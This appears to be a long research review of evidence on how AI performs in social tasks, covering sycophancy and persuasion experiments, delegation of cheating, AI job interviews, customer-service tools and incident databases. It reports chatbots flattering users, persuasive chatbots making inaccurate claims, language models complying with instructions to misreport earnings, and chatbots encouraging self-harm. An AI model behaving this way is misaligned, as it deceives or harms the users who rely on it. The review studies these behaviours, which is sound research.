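The comparison group makes these effects hard to interpret. In the live experiment, Cheng and colleagues instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so the results compare a flattering chatbot with a harshly critical one. Some of the gap may exist because the critical chatbot persuaded people to apologise for things that were not their fault, since nobody had established who was right in the real conflicts. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral group and explain that people often took neutral answers as approval. They also measured people's intentions right after one conversation,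 not whether anyone later made up with a friend.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer experiment that included a neutral chatbot. The researchers assigned 1,364 US adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. At the end, users of the flattering version rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact 5.51 out of 7, while users of the neutral version rated theirs 5.70. Users of the flattering version were also nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. But they spent just as much time with other people, and the drop in satisfaction was only a fifth of a standard deviation.

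In a separate test with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that users blamed the other person no more, and considered that person's perspective no less, after one conversation with a flattering chatbot than after one with a neutral chatbot. This suggests that the critical chatbot produced part of the effect that Cheng and colleagues measured. The two findings could both be true, because someone can lose interest in apologising without blaming the other person more.

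### Flattering advice compared with no advice

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compares decisions made after talking to a chatbot with decisions made without one, which is the comparison someone needs when deciding whether to ask a chatbot at all. In the experiment, 1,510 US adults each made ten decisions drawn at random from 30 kinds, such as splitting money with a stranger, estimating a tax bill and choosing how much to invest in shares. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes before deciding.

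The chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the arguments it raised supported the user's initial leaning, but it still pulled people away from that leaning. Without a chat, people who leaned in opposite directions made choices about one standard deviation apart, and the chat narrowed this gap by about a fifth. Telling the chatbot to be more supportive raised the share of supporting arguments to 77% and removed most of the narrowing, but did not make the gap larger than it was without AI. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the ordinary chatbot to push people further apart.

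The likely explanation is that even a biased adviser supplies facts and some counterarguments. In tasks with a correct answer, the chat improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. For the other tasks, a narrower gap doesn't show that anyone decided better, because someone who planned to give generously and then gave less has also moved away from their initial leaning.

These results may not carry over to quarrels. A user who is wrong about a tax bill has little pride at stake, and the chatbot can read the whole problem, whereas a user describing a fight with a sister gives only one side. Users' reactions to flattery also differed between studies. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more flattering chatbot slightly less useful, but when 500 people tried all three of Ibrahim and colleagues' versions on a personal problem, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one.

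Newer models still show the tendency. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models, including those behind the leading chat products of September 2026. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments on average, though most were less one-sided than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment. One-sidedness showed no significant trend after 2024.

### Moving political opinions

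*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI can change users' opinions, rather than follow them as it does in flattery experiments. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

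The average chatbot moved opinions by 9.4 points more than the control condition, in conversations that typically took nine minutes. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, or about 4 points.

The researchers varied many features of the chatbots to find out what made them persuasive:

- **Size:** using ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points.
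- **Later training:** two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points.
- **Choosing among replies:** for openly available models, generating at least 12 replies and sending the one that a second model predicted would persuade best added 2.3 points.
- **Instructions:** telling the chatbot to use facts and evidence gave an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as it could.
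- **Personal information:** letting the chatbot use what it knew about the listener added only 0.4 points.

Moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which draws on personal experiences, depend more on the listener. Both were less persuasive than a simple instruction to persuade. The task was persuasion, but the chatbots did best at the part that resembles writing a briefing paper. This is the opposite of what people would predict if they expected AI to fail at changing minds because it lacks human warmth.

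Overall, fact-checking rated 81% of the chatbots' claims as accurate. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Chatbots with the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved opinions by an estimated 15.9 points. They made 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which about 30%, or six or seven, were inaccurate. The average conversation contained about one inaccurate claim.

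When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make up information, it produced more false claims but was no more persuasive, so the false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. The errors look like a by-product of packing a conversation with claims, and a developer might be able to remove them without making the model much less persuasive.

Participants were paid to take part, and the researchers doubt that many people would choose to have long political arguments with a chatbot. The models tested are also old. A newer experiment, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), reports that AI now beats skilled people at written persuasion. If failing to persuade counts as an error, AI errs less often than the experts in this kind of social task.

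### Harm from success

The same ability can correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory talk with GPT-4 Turbo. The chatbot used evidence to respond to the reasons some participants gave for their belief, while a comparison group discussed an unrelated topic with it. The conversations about the conspiracy theory reduced belief in it by about 20%, and the effect was still present two months later.

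Later experiments support this finding. *Just the facts* describes a test of eight variations of the conversation, with 1,297 participants. The effect persisted in most of the variations. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, reports a similar result for beliefs tied to a long-standing prejudice.

A chatbot that talks someone out of a conspiracy theory and one that talks someone into it may be equally good at persuasion. A tester who scores them by how often they change a mind would give both the same error rate. The formula for expected loss has the same gap if *p* counts only failures to do what the operator wanted. Let *e* be the average loss from a failure, after any correction, and let *h* be the net loss from a success. The expected loss is then

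$$L = p\,e + (1-p)\,h + v$$

In debunking, *h* is negative because success leaves people better off. It is large for a chatbot built to talk patients out of a medicine they need. Suppose, with invented figures, that a failed attempt causes a loss of 1 in wasted time (*e*), a successful one causes a loss of 20 (*h*), and nobody checks the conversations. If the chatbot fails 60% of the time, the average loss per conversation is 8.6. If it improves and fails only 20% of the time, the average loss rises to 16.2. A more capable AI does more harm whenever *h* is greater than *e*.

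A tester who wanted to take everyone affected into account would instead have to count every harmful success as an error. This is straightforward for the medicine. For a tax policy, the tester would have to decide which opinion people ought to hold. Few testers would want to do that, so they would probably check the claims but not the conclusion, and a campaign that used only true but one-sided claims would pass.

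Technical work can also do harm by succeeding: a program that steals passwords is harmful only if it works. Persuasion is unusual because the person harmed may agree with the result. Someone whose password is stolen eventually notices a strange withdrawal, but someone talked into a bad decision may defend it for years, so people probably seldom detect this kind of harm, even when they are paying attention.

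### Cheating through a machine

Users can also give an AI a harmful goal without spelling it out. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied this with a standard test of honesty in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Participants saw ten die rolls in private and earned one cent per point they reported, so reporting a 6 every time paid best. In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine do it, and the way they instructed the machine varied.

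| Who reported, and how people instructed the machine | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant reported the rolls | 95% |
| A machine, following a rule for each number | about 75% |
| A machine, trained on examples that the participant chose | about 50% |
| A machine, set on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | about 15% |

To cheat with rules, a participant had to write something like "if the roll is 2, report 6". With the dial, they could ask for profit without specifying any false reports. Köbis and colleagues think this makes it easier to cheat and still feel honest. A second experiment with 801 people made delegation optional, and the half who chose it behaved much like the participants in the first experiment.

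Giving instructions through a dial may contribute more to cheating than delegating to a machine does. No participant in these experiments used a dial to instruct a human assistant, so the experiments can't show whether people would cheat just as much through a person who accepted vague orders. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and participants did not ask for reliably more cheating from machines than from people.

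The agents' behavior differed more than the instructions did. About 15% of the instructions asked for full cheating, according to the people who wrote them. Köbis and colleagues gave these to four language models, which obeyed about 95% of the time, and to people who would earn more by obeying. The human agents obeyed only about 25% to 40% of the time across this task and a second one about tax, and many reported the true rolls instead. Out of 100 people giving instructions, about 14 would therefore get full cheating from a machine and about 4 to 6 would get it from a human, a difference due entirely to the human agents' refusals.

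The second task was closer to everyday life. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare it for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. In this task they did ask machines to cheat slightly more than human agents, telling them to declare an average of 82.9% of the income, compared with 85.0% for humans. The models complied with about 60% of the requests for full cheating, much less often than in the die-roll task.

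Reminding the models that dishonesty is wrong reduced their cheating in most versions of the test. An explicit ban on misreporting, added at the end of the user's instructions, worked best. But a company would have to foresee how a model might cheat on each task and write a ban for it. The models tested were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which are several generations old. Current models may refuse more often, although GPT-4, the oldest of the four, was the easiest to restrain.

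These results fit poorly with the common view about social tasks. Copying a number from a die has about as little social content as a task can have, and Köbis and colleagues write that die rolling and tax evasion have "no social component". Yet delegating the die task led to more dishonest results. The models also cheated less in the task with an obvious moral dimension. But the two tasks also differ in other ways, including who loses the money, so the drop from 95% to 60% can't be attributed to the moral content alone.

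### Varying social content with the stakes held constant

None of these experiments varied social content while keeping the stakes the same. Cheng and colleagues studied only personal conflicts, and Hackenburg and colleagues studied only political persuasion. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment with 30 kinds of decision came closest. It compared moral tasks with non-moral ones, and tasks that required reasoning about another player with those that did not, and found no significant difference in how the chatbot affected people's choices.

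That is weak evidence against a special danger in social tasks. The stakes ranged from a few cents to a hypothetical programme for curing 100 sick people. The researchers measured how far apart people's choices were, not how much anyone lost. None of the seven tasks with a correct answer was moral or involved another player, so they could measure accuracy only where there was no social content.

A better experiment would build the social and technical tasks from the same case. Suppose each participant supervises a real online worker whose mistake has reduced a shared $20 bonus. In the technical version, the participant uses a log to work out how much of the $20 the mistake cost. In the normative version, the log includes that figure, and the participant decides how much the worker should fairly repay. In both versions, the answer is between $0 and $20, the amount comes out of the worker's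 pay, and the worker can't appeal, so the most anyone can lose is the same.

Half of the participants in each version would get advice from an AI and half from a person. The log settles the correct answer in the technical version. In the normative version, the researchers could use the average verdict of a panel that had seen the case without any advice. If *Y* is the average distance from the reference answer in dollars, the quantity of interest is

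$$(Y_{\text{normative, AI}} - Y_{\text{normative, human}}) - (Y_{\text{technical, AI}} - Y_{\text{technical, human}})$$

A positive result would mean that replacing a human adviser with AI does more damage in the normative task. The researchers could also measure detection by making some of the advice wrong by $8 in both versions and counting how often participants correct it. An interpersonal version, in which the participant might have to persuade the worker to stay for a second round worth $20, is harder to match because the outcome would depend on the worker's mood as well as on the advice.

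Comparing two differences takes a lot of people. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap of *δ* standard deviations at the usual 5% threshold, each of the four groups needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{5.6}{\delta}\right)^2$$

participants. A gap of 0.2, about the size of the effects in the three-week flattery experiment, would require 784 people per group, or 3,136 in all. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited more than twenty times as many. A gap of 0.1 would require four times as many people, and the panel's verdicts would have to be consistent enough for a difference that small to mean anything.

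## Field experiments in job interviews and customer service

The strongest evidence against the claim comes from real workplaces. When AI interviewed job applicants or suggested replies to customer support agents, average results held steady or improved. The best-known cases cited to support the claim, Klarna and Air Canada, do not show that AI handled the social part of a conversation badly.

### Job interviews with an AI voice agent

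In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested an AI interviewer on people applying for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025, the recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. The researchers randomly assigned 40,103 of the eligible applications to an AI voice agent, 13,557 to a human recruiter and 13,396 to a choice between the two.

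A full interview took 10 to 20 minutes. Recruiters and the AI used the same guide, which covered up to 14 topics such as commuting, work experience and career goals, and both could ask follow-up questions. The AI told applicants at the start that it was not human. Applicants then took a language and analytical test, and a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the scores before deciding whether to make an offer. The AI therefore took over only the interpersonal part of the task.

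| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | +12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | +18% |
| Were still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | +17% |

For every 1,000 applicants, the AI interviews led to about eight more people still employed a month after starting. In a survey of the firm's recruiters, 48% predicted lower retention with AI and only 13% predicted higher.

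Among people who started the job, 82% in both groups were still there a month later, which suggests that the additional offers did not come from recruiters lowering their standards. The gain in retention came entirely from more people starting the job. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report no decline in the productivity of the workers hired.

Applicants were about equally satisfied with AI and human interviews. On a ten-point scale, their willingness to recommend the firm averaged 8.97 after an AI interview and 8.84 after a human one, a difference that could be due to chance. They found the AI less natural, but a smaller share reported gender discrimination (3.3%, compared with 6.0% of those who spoke to a recruiter). Only 14% of the people invited to the survey completed it, and the 6.0% represents about 20 people. Transcripts show that 5% of applicants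 in the AI group ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to a machine, and that the AI system failed in another 7% of interviews.

Of the applicants who made a choice, 78% chose the AI, perhaps because it could interview them at any hour. Those who chose the AI had lower test scores than those who chose a recruiter. A company that let applicants choose and then compared the two groups would therefore underestimate its AI interviewer.

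### Why the AI interviews did better

The AI covered more of the interview guide than the recruiters did. Half of its interviews reached at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of theirs. Part of this difference arose because recruiters ended about 25% of interviews early when an applicant seemed unsuitable, while the AI did so in about 7%. Stopping early saves time, but it may exclude people who would have done well.

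Applicants also talked to the AI in ways that recruiters tend to reward, with more back-and-forth and fewer short murmurs of agreement. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, warns that an interview can reward a way of speaking that has nothing to do with job performance, so these patterns don't prove that the interviews revealed who would be good at the job. The retention and productivity results are better evidence that the extra information was useful.

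The experiment changed how recruiters judged applicants as well as who interviewed them. Recruiters judged the applicants they had interviewed themselves, but they judged the AI's applicants from recordings and transcripts. They gave the AI interviews slightly higher scores, 2.01 out of 3 compared with 1.90, but relied on those scores less and on the language test more. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from having someone other than the interviewer judge the applicant, which a firm could also do by having one person interview and another judge.

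Among successful applicants interviewed remotely, the median time from interview to offer was 6.7 days in the AI group and 2.6 days in the human group, because recruiters took longer to review interviews they had not conducted. At Philippine wages, a human interview costs an estimated $2.48 and an AI interview between $1.30 and $3.03, so the firm might not save money.

Nobody followed the rejected applicants to see who would have been good at the job. Because applicants were randomly assigned, we can tell that AI interviews did not lead to more rejections overall, but they could have led recruiters to reject different people. For example, if the AI misunderstood a particular accent, applicants with that accent could have done worse even though the average result improved.

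A second hiring experiment, *Better Together* (2025), had a similar result. Recruiters used a report on each applicant's AI interview, and hiring managers then made the final decision without knowing how applicants had been screened. Among 36,862 applicants, this process raised the final-round pass rate by 20 percentage points compared with ordinary résumé screening. But only about a quarter of the invited applicants finished the AI interview, so some of the gain may have come from less motivated people dropping out.

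### Suggested replies for support agents

AI can also suggest what a person should say. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses. A tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3 used the text of each chat to suggest replies and links to technical documents. Agents could edit or ignore the suggestions.

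The software company introduced the tool gradually, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, because only two trainers were available and the budget was limited. The researchers could therefore compare the change in each agent's results after getting the tool with the change among agents who did not have it yet. Managers chose who went first, and they chose agents who were already somewhat more productive, so the comparison is less reliable than a randomised one. In a pilot with about 50 workers, a random half got the tool, and the effects on productivity were similar.

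With the tool, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour, an increase of 0.30 from an average of 1.97. Nearly all of this came from handling 0.37 more chats per hour, which would add about 0.30 resolved problems at the usual resolution rate of 82%. The share of problems resolved rose by a statistically insignificant 1.3 percentage points, and customer satisfaction didn't change.

Less skilled and less experienced agents gained the most, with productivity rising by 30%. Agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

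The likely reason is that the developers gave extra weight to top performers' chats when training the system. They also trained it to prefer replies that expressed empathy. So it could pass on skills that a good agent might find hard to explain, such as knowing when to reassure a frustrated customer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that less skilled agents started writing more like skilled ones. Customers became more polite and asked for a manager less often, and fewer new agents quit. The social side of the work seems to have improved along with the technical side.

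### Better ratings without better solutions

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger randomised trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. It covered 5,940 fairly new customer service agents who handled chats about refunds, exchanges and deliveries. For four weeks in early 2024, a random 2,895 of them had an AI assistant that suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it.

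Agents with the assistant identified problems 7.9% faster. Their average rating rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale, and the share of dissatisfied customers fell by 1.2 percentage points. These effects are small partly because agents used a suggestion in only about a fifth of their chats. However, customers were just as likely to return with the same problem within three days, which happened after 38% of chats.

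The AI assistant could make an agent quicker and clearer, but it couldn't authorise a refund that Alibaba's rules did not allow. Customer ratings improved, but the data on repeat contacts showed no benefit. A faster conversation has some value to a customer even if the answer is the same, but this result is another reason not to treat satisfaction as proof that AI solved the problem.

Agents in the top fifth by previous ratings did worse with the assistant. Their share of dissatisfied customers rose by 7 percentage points, and repeat contacts rose by 0.9 points. They spent more time in other chats and took longer to reply, which may have left customers waiting.

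Luck may explain some of this pattern, because agents with unusually good or bad ratings one month tend to return toward their usual level the next. The bottom fifth's average rating rose from 2.18 to 2.98, and the estimated effect of the assistant was also about 0.8 points, so the estimate attributes almost none of the rise to ordinary recovery. But Ni and colleagues obtained similar results when they grouped agents by other measures, such as speed, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found a small loss of quality among the best agents.

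### Klarna's return to human agents

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the usual example of a firm that replaced its support staff with AI and regretted it. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million chats in a month, two-thirds of the total, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that Klarna was hiring people so that customers could always reach a human.

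Siemiatkowski acknowledged that focusing too heavily on costs could lead to "lower quality", according to CX Today's *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*. He did not say how often the assistant gave wrong answers, or whether customers disliked its answers or just wanted to talk to a person. He also described access to a human as important to the brand, which would be a reason to offer it even if the assistant made no mistakes.

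Klarna kept using the assistant. CX Dive reported that it was still handling two-thirds of enquiries and that repeat issues had fallen by 25% since its launch. The new recruits were mainly meant to replace human agents at outside contractors, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO* reports that Siemiatkowski rejected headlines about a failure and said the company was giving AI more customer service work.

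These statements come from the company itself, which has a reputation to protect. A fall in repeat issues could mean that the assistant solved more problems or that customers gave up, and there was no control group. The case is therefore weak evidence for either side. The company decided it needed to offer more human contact, but that does not show that its AI made more errors in emotional conversations than in simple account enquiries.

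### Air Canada's refund promise

In the Air Canada case, the chatbot's answer was clearly wrong. On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. According to a page linked from its answer, the airline did not accept applications after travel.

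Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36, applied for the reduced fare and spent months trying to get a partial refund. An Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused to pay the difference. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information the chatbot provided. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled that a company is responsible for everything on its website and that customers don't have to check one part against another. It awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

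The airline never explained how the chatbot worked. The law firm McMillan notes in *A Word of Caution* that the ruling leaves unclear whether the chatbot used AI. The conversation also predates ChatGPT's release, so the case provides little evidence about current language models.

The chatbot misstated a refund rule, which the airline could have checked against its own policy in seconds. The mistake had nothing to do with the customer's grief, and a wrong answer about baggage fees would have had the same cause. The error was costly because nobody at the airline checked the answer before Moffatt relied on it, and because the airline then refused to honour it. Other passengers may have received the same answer and given up, in which case the C$812.02 understates the total loss.

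### What the successful cases share

| Case | Limits on the conversation | Human control | What the company could measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI job interviews | A guide with up to 14 topics | A recruiter makes the decision | Job starts and retention after a month |
| Software support | No suggestions on topics with too little training data | An agent chooses what to send | Problems resolved per hour |
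| Alibaba | Company rules limit the solutions | An agent chooses what to send | Ratings and repeat contacts within three days |
| Klarna | Mainly easy questions | Customers can ask for a person | Repeat issues |
| Air Canada | Unknown | No check before the customer relied on the answer | Refund claims and complaints |

The three workplaces with the best evidence all had a narrow task, results within a month and a person who could reject what the AI produced. These features seem to explain the outcomes better than the amount of social content does. The interviews went well even though they were highly interpersonal, and Air Canada's error concerned a simple rule.

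The AI interviewer probably had an advantage mainly because its task was narrow. Jabarian and Henkel attribute the advantage to consistency, since hundreds of conversations are easier to compare when they cover the same topics. The advantage would shrink in interviews for senior posts, where the best next question often depends on an unexpected answer. Jabarian cautions in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* that voice AI currently suits high-volume, structured roles best.

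When results come quickly, a company can see whether the AI is working and stop using it if it isn't. A recruiter knows within weeks whether a new employee has turned up, whereas the benefits of therapy may take months to appear. But a company can still miss harm that it doesn't measure, as the multitask argument implies. For example, it would not learn from one-month retention that a recruiter had wrongly rejected a good applicant, or from problems resolved per hour that a customer had given up.

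The value of the human decision is harder to judge because recruiters decided in every group of the interview experiment, which leaves no comparison with an AI deciding alone. A recruiter can spot a broken call or a weak answer in a transcript, but can't know what an applicant would have said to a better question. To find out how much the interview guide and the human decision each matter, a firm would have to vary them separately, for example by letting the AI depart from the guide in some interviews and make the final decision in others.

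Companies also choose where to test AI, and they are likely to start where they expect it to work. PSG had tried its AI interviewer before the experiment began. The successes therefore show that AI can do some social work well, but they don't show that it would do equally well in an average social task.

Debt collection casts doubt on the idea that these features are enough. The creditor can easily measure the result, yet Jabarian and Henkel cite experiments by James Choi and colleagues in which AI was less effective than people at collecting debts by phone. Measuring the money collected helps a creditor notice that the AI is doing badly, which raises the detection rate but does not lower the error rate. One possible explanation is that job applicants want to cooperate, while debtors may find it easier to put off a machine than a person. AI did well in the political persuasion experiments,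 but the researchers paid people to take part in the conversation.

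## Incident databases and the problem of missing totals

Public databases of AI incidents collect reports of harm from many countries and industries, so they cover a wider range of failures than experiments in a few carefully run workplaces can. But they contain only failures, and nobody counts how often people used AI for the same tasks without trouble. The databases therefore can't show whether AI does more harm per use in social tasks than in technical ones.

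### Matching incidents to tasks

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reported harms and near misses, drawn mostly from news articles. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) used it to connect real failures to O\*NET tasks. They started with all 1,256 incidents recorded up to November 2025 and used GPT-5 to pick out the 286 in which a worker or organisation was using AI to do, assist or manage a job task.

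The researchers started with 2,078 computer-based O\*NET tasks that AI was likely to affect and kept 171 that several surveyed workers knew well. GPT-5 matched 214 of the 286 incidents to at least one of these tasks, and the matches covered 93 tasks. One incident could involve several tasks, such as legal research and drafting, so there were 482 incident-task pairs.

The researchers then compared each system's behavior with what workers would have wanted. For tasks they knew, 202 workers had rated which traits they preferred in an AI on 12 pairs of opposites, such as warm or business-like, fast or explainable, and imaginative or practical. For each pairing, GPT-5 read the news reports and judged whether the AI had shown a trait when the worker needed its opposite, and whether the incident would have been avoided without that trait. A mismatch counted as a cause if both answers were yes and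 the surveyed workers preferred the opposite trait.

The causal judgments therefore come from a language model reading press coverage. Two researchers reviewed its answers for 100 incidents, and their agreed verdicts closely matched the model's (a kappa of 0.90). But they saw the model's answers first, which makes agreement more likely than if they had judged the incidents from scratch. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues acknowledge that this method can't establish causes the way a controlled experiment would.

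### What the mismatches show

At least one mismatch contributed to 179 of the 214 incidents, or about 84%. The share was 97% in legal work, 90% in engineering, 89% in both education and creative work, and 81% in data analysis, the lowest of the 12 sectors.

The legal figure means that nearly all the legal incidents involved a mismatch. It doesn't depend on how many legal incidents there were, so it doesn't show that AI does badly at normative tasks. Engineering, which has much less social content, had the second-highest figure.

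Much of the 84% also follows from how the study defined the traits. The most common mismatch, found in 58.8% of mismatched pairings, was an AI that was "basic" when workers wanted it to be "precise". GPT-5's instructions describe basic as "fast and simple even if less perfect", which fits almost any system that has made a mistake. In legal work, the usual problem was an AI that was too imaginative, which mostly meant it had invented references. Calling this a trait mismatch adds little to saying the references were false.

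In human resources, recruitment systems were mostly too fast and too final, when workers wanted decisions that people could understand and challenge. This result rests on very few cases. Excessive speed contributed to 11 pairings, and the task that the paper examines most closely appears in only 10 incidents. The main example also concerns dismissal rather than recruitment. Amazon's software for managing Flex delivery drivers dismissed people for lateness even when traffic had held them up, and humans rarely reviewed its decisions. Dismissing someone is a normative task, and a manager who can't see the reasons for a dismissal will struggle to notice that it was unfair. In the AI job interviews in the Philippines, by contrast, a recruiter could read each transcript before deciding.

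No workplace incident came from an AI that was too warm or too concerned with people's feelings, and excessive politeness contributed to only 0.4% of pairings. GPT-5 had instructions to leave out incidents that affected only customers, users or the public, which may explain the apparent conflict with evidence that flattery can mislead people. The count would therefore exclude a chatbot that harmed someone who had turned to it for comfort at home, where too much warmth seems most likely to do damage. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues add that harm from flattery takes time to appear and may not make the news.

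The study also has no comparison group of AI uses that went well. If *m* is the share of all uses that involve a mismatch, then

$$\frac{\text{risk of an incident with a mismatch}}{\text{risk of an incident without one}} = \frac{179/35}{m/(1-m)}$$

If half of all uses involve a mismatch, a mismatch makes an incident about five times as likely. If 84% do, a mismatch makes no difference, and if 90% do, uses with a mismatch are safer. To find this share, *m*, someone would have to rate the traits of the AI systems used in a sample of ordinary working days.

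### More incidents but a lower rate

The same problem arises when comparing tasks. The expected number of incidents in a database is

$$I = N \cdot h \cdot q$$

where *N* is the number of times people used AI for the task, *h* is the number of harms per use, and *q* is the share of harms that reach the database. Someone who counts incidents sees only *I*. The next table uses invented figures for two tasks.

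| Task (invented figures) | Uses | Harms per million uses | Total harms | Share reported | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | 50 million | 10 | 500 | 10% | 50 |
| Maintaining live databases | 1 million | 100 | 100 | 10% | 10 |

Counselling has five times as many incidents as the other task because people use AI for it fifty times as often, but it does a tenth of the harm per use. If the harms were equally serious, a regulator who ranked the two tasks by number of incidents would wrongly conclude that counselling was the riskier one to delegate.

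A different reporting rate could reverse the result again. If only 0.5% of the counselling harms reached the incident database, 50 incidents would correspond to 10,000 harms, or 200 per million uses, which is twice the rate for database maintenance. The ranking depends on the number of uses (*N*) and the reporting rate (*q*), which incident databases don't contain.

The rate *h* would also depend on how often people catch the AI's errors, not only on how often it makes them. If every uncorrected error does harm, *h* equals *p*(1 − *d*), where *p* is the error rate and *d* is the share of errors people catch in time. The invented rate of 100 harms per million uses could come from 1,000 errors of which people catch 90%, or from 100 errors of which they catch none. Better checking would help a lot in the second case, while the first might call for a better AI.

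*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of the number of incidents and their rate moving in opposite directions. The study looked at conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

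| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% |

The number of entries rose sixfold, while the estimated harm per conversation fell by about 45%. Total harm still increased, because use grew faster than the chatbots improved.

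These are rough estimates. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that other chatbots had the same kinds of users and gave the same kinds of answers as ChatGPT. They also took the failure rates of 60% and 33% from OpenAI's tests on challenging conversations, so these rates are probably too high for ordinary conversations. They estimated only a 59% probability that use rose while harm per conversation fell.

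The entries are also not comparable units. Six of the twelve from 2025 concern individual people, three describe safety tests, and three combine many cases into one story. A language model estimated that the twelve represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms in total, nearly all from two of the combined stories.

### Whose stories reach a database

A harm has to pass six filters before it becomes an entry in an incident database. Someone must notice it, recognise that AI played a part, keep a record and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the case must fit its definition of an incident. Mengesha and colleagues point out that biases at these filters multiply. If 80% of one kind of harm passes each filter and 50% of another kind does, 26% of the first kind reaches the database, compared with less than 2% of the second.

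According to Mengesha and colleagues, the harms most likely to be reported are sudden and dramatic, and happen to an individual who speaks English and has the means to complain publicly. As an example of a harm that would probably go unreported, they describe a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. Thousands of people might pay more for a loan, but a journalist would have no obvious person to interview.

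This bias probably makes social tasks look worse. A newspaper can tell the story of a person whom AI harmed in a conversation or wrongly cut off from benefits, but a business has good reason to keep quiet when a faulty program corrupts its accounts.

A second bias works in the other direction. If a chatbot persuades a manager to give an employee an unfairly harsh appraisal, neither of them may ever realise that the advice was bad, so the harm fails at the first filter. If errors in social tasks are harder to notice, the databases will miss a larger share of them. The harder they are to notice, the less the incident counts will support that part of the claim. Nobody has measured which bias is larger.

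The habits of a few contributors also affect what the AI Incident Database records. Mengesha and colleagues counted 123 named people who had sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, mostly after coming across an article while reading the news. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, warn that such data usually reflect reporting behaviour more than how often incidents occur. They also found that the number of articles attached to an incident is a poor measure of public attention, because one prolific contributor often supplies many of them.

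Companies with many users also appear more often in incident databases. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, linked OpenAI to more of them than any company that files reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, except Alphabet. It also notes that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies.

Even changes over time within one kind of task are hard to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that growing interest in AI leads to more reports, so reports can rise along with use even if AI is no more harmful. Later, as AI becomes routine, newspapers may stop covering failures they would once have reported.

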